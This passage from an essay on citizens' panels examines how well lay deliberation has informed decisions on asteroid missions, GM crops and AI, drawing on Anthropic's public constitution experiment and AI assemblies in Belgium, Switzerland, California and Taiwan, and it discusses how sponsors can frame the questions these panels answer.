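NASA's programme managers had also reacted badly when the social scientists proposed broader questions about the mission. The teams agreed to discuss how to capture an asteroid, but not whether to. Many scientists doubted that the mission was worthwhile, and NASA cancelled it in 2017. Nobody can say whether the public would have spotted the weakness of the whole plan, because the organisers didn't ask them whether the mission should go ahead.

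The forum participants learned quickly and mentioned twice as many plausible problems in governing planetary defence as the briefing material had. They also wanted NASA to lead the work, whereas many people at NASA thought it should only support astronomers. The agency opened a planetary defence office in January 2016, but its inspector general had already criticised its running of the asteroid programme before the forums took place, so the participants can't take much of the credit.

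### What lay people notice

A panel is more likely to notice a missing option or a doubtful assumption about everyday life than a technical fault. Suppose one person in 50 would notice that people without smartphones can't use a proposed appeal system. If panellists notice independently, a panel of 15 has a 26 per cent chance of including someone who does, and a panel of 60 has a 70 per cent chance. If only one person in 10,000 could spot a fault in the system's code, a panel of 60 has a 0.6 per cent chance of including someone who could. Briefings help, but a few weekends is too little time to teach panellists software engineering.

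The cases only partly support this. The NASA participants added problems the experts had left out. Many people in the GM debate asked who would pay if GM pollen contaminated a neighbour's crop, and the government later promised to consult on compensation. But its own advisory commission had raised the same question, so the public may not have told the government anything new.

The Boston panel counts against the idea that outsiders will question popular assumptions. According to a member of its steering committee, the experts had presented no evidence that computers in schools improved learning, yet the panel "joined the rush to hardwire every school". If that account is fair, the panellists accepted a popular assumption without evidence, though Guston points out that they may have had other reasons for wanting computers in schools. Another participant said the panel "didn't come up with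 anything new".

### Panels on AI

AI companies and governments have tried several versions of the method, mostly without the long cross-examination of experts. None of the exercises below legally required the recipient to reply.

| Exercise | Participants | Who received the result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | The company | A test model, and one principle for a later product |
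| Belgium, 2024 | 60 residents | Belgian and EU policymakers, companies and a foundation | No policy change clearly due to the panel |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 residents | Politicians and society in general | Organisers are looking for ways to use the proposals |
| California, 2026 | Any resident | The governor | A promise that the results will help guide policy |

#### A constitution by vote

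Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written account of how they should behave. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited a sample of Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The company turned the popular proposals into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The small model did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the company's version, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

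The public version put more emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic later used a principle from this work, on respecting disability rights, for Claude 3, released in March 2024. This is a good example of lay people supplying a missing option, since people don't need to understand machine learning to notice that a list of rules neglects disabled people. But participants never met or questioned an expert, so the exercise was closer to an opinion survey than a Danish panel. Anthropic also decided which results to keep. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

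#### Sixty Belgians

Belgium held its panel while it chaired meetings of the EU's governments. The organisers posted 16,200 invitations and received 1,170 replies. They chose 60 of the people who replied to reflect the population's mix of regions, ages and education, with extra places for the young. The panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024. Only three members dropped out, perhaps because the organisers offered €320, childcare, and hotel rooms for those who lived far away.

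The EU's institutions had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could not change it. According to the official announcement in Press Club Brussels' *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, there was "still some distance" between citizens' concerns and the Act. The organisers hoped instead to inspire the EU's priorities for the next five years. A foreign ministry official promised to pass the panel's work on to politicians, but did not promise that they would respond. The members wrote in their report that they expected politicians to follow it up and that the Belgian media's lack of interest had surprised them.

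The members changed their minds considerably, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

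The Swiss participants also became more favourable to AI, whereas the British groups became more worried about GM crops. Learning about a technology can evidently make people more or less favourable to it, depending on the subject and on who teaches them. The Belgian members wrote that AI could raise unemployment and lower people's pay, which seems inconsistent with their low final score for the threat to jobs.

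The organisers had left out how AI works because they thought citizens' expertise was "social and human, not technological". The panel was therefore unlikely to find technical errors. But one member did find an ambiguity in the panel's own text. It recommended that polluters pay for AI's environmental costs, and he asked whether the polluter was the developer or the user. The organisers recorded his objection, and the recommendation stayed in. A lawyer drafting a tax on AI's energy use would have to answer the same question.

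#### Forty people in Lausanne

The Swiss assembly met for four days in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing to attend. Those volunteers were more educated than the other respondents, and fewer of them were on the political right. The organisers partly corrected for this by selecting 40 members in a weighted draw. About 38 per cent of the final group had a degree, compared with 49 per cent of the volunteers.

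One of the assembly's ideas was to label what people make, whereas India and the EU have chosen to label what AI makes. Labelling human work could become more useful as AI content becomes more common than human work. The members suggested a tamper-proof digital signature as proof of human creation. But a signature can only show who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since, so a person could sign a picture that an AI model made. The assembly had proposed an option that officials had neglected, but with a technical flaw, much as one would expect from a lay panel.

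The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers' report, calls the assembly's 20 proposals a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political discussion. Two members of the Swiss parliament spoke on its first day, but parliament had not asked for the assembly's advice.

#### California and Taiwan

California opened its programme to every resident in May 2026. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants asked for AI companies to be held responsible for harm, for limits on the resources that AI consumes, and for rules on safe uses. Because participation was open, the programme probably attracted people with strong views, as the GM meetings did.

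Taiwan's experience comes closest to showing that a panel can lead to a law. In March 2024, its digital ministry recruited about 450 people by text message for an online discussion of fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. That July, parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers, a measure participants had strongly supported. Fraud was already a major political issue, so the panel may only have sped up the law or made it easier to pass. Still, the ministry that ran the panel was also drafting rules on the subject, an advantage the Belgian and Swiss organisers didn't have.

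### Who chose the question?

Critics object that sponsors can choose and frame panels to get the answer they want. Petit and Oleart (2026) make this case in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, after attending every session of the Belgian panel and of a 2023 panel in which 150 EU citizens discussed virtual worlds.

The European Commission asked the second panel what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", which assumed that Europe should develop them. Early on, an improvised comedy troupe answered participants' questions alongside the experts. One expert session included a promotional video from the carmaker Renault, with no critical reply. One participant still asked for a definition of the metaverse in the last working group of the final session. Only one of the 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation.

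In Belgium, more than 40 experts took part, but Petit and Oleart found no trade unions or critical digital rights groups among them. The organisers also changed the experts for the final weekend because they thought the early sessions had made members too negative about AI. This is the most damaging evidence, since an organiser who adjusts the teaching in response to members' opinions is influencing those opinions as well as informing members.

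The Belgian panel's proposals weaken Petit and Oleart's argument that the panels built support for policies that serve large technology companies. Petit and Oleart say the panel's economic proposals mostly favoured private investment and low taxes, but its members also called monopolies in AI unsustainable, suggested a tax on robots and wanted compensation for artists whose work AI models imitate. Microsoft and Google are unlikely to have chosen those proposals. This suggests that the organisers did not fully control the panel's answers, even though they controlled the questions and most of the information.

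The most common remedy sponsors have tried is an oversight committee, which works only if it is independent of the organisers and their aims. The Belgian committee was supposed to promote the panel as well as judge it. In Boston, six of the 12 steering committee members also appeared as experts. The GM debate did better. Its steering board included supporters, opponents and undecided people, and its outside evaluators could publish their criticisms.

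Letting a panel set its own questions further reduces the sponsor's control. The Swiss members chose their own five issues, and in an exit survey they rated the organisers' neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But they could not know what the organisers had left out. EPFL, a university, hosted the assembly through its AI Center, and one of its own professors gave the main introduction to AI. The members then proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example. This doesn't show that anyone steered them, because universities were also the most trusted organisations in the survey taken beforehand, but an outside host would have removed the doubt.

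Letting panellists choose their subject also has a drawback. The Boston panellists used that freedom to avoid everything officials were about to decide. NASA's participants had almost no such freedom, and their answer reached the decision-makers in time. A sponsor that asks a narrow question gets an answer that is easier to use, but the question may leave out the most important mistake.

The German-speaking region of Belgium combines the two approaches. Since 2019, a permanent council of citizens there has chosen subjects for randomly selected assemblies. The regional parliament has to discuss each assembly's recommendations in public, and politicians must give reasons for rejecting any of them. Politicians keep the final decision, but their explanation lets the assembly check whether they understood the proposal and makes a mistaken reason for rejecting it easier to expose.

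Several people now want permanent or larger assemblies on AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing one for Britain. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee asked for a citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology, as Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. This independence would address the problem of sponsors influencing the questions. But companies and governments would not have to respond to the assembly unless they had agreed to do so beforehand. Like the Boston panel, it could have well-informed members whose conclusions nobody was obliged to read.
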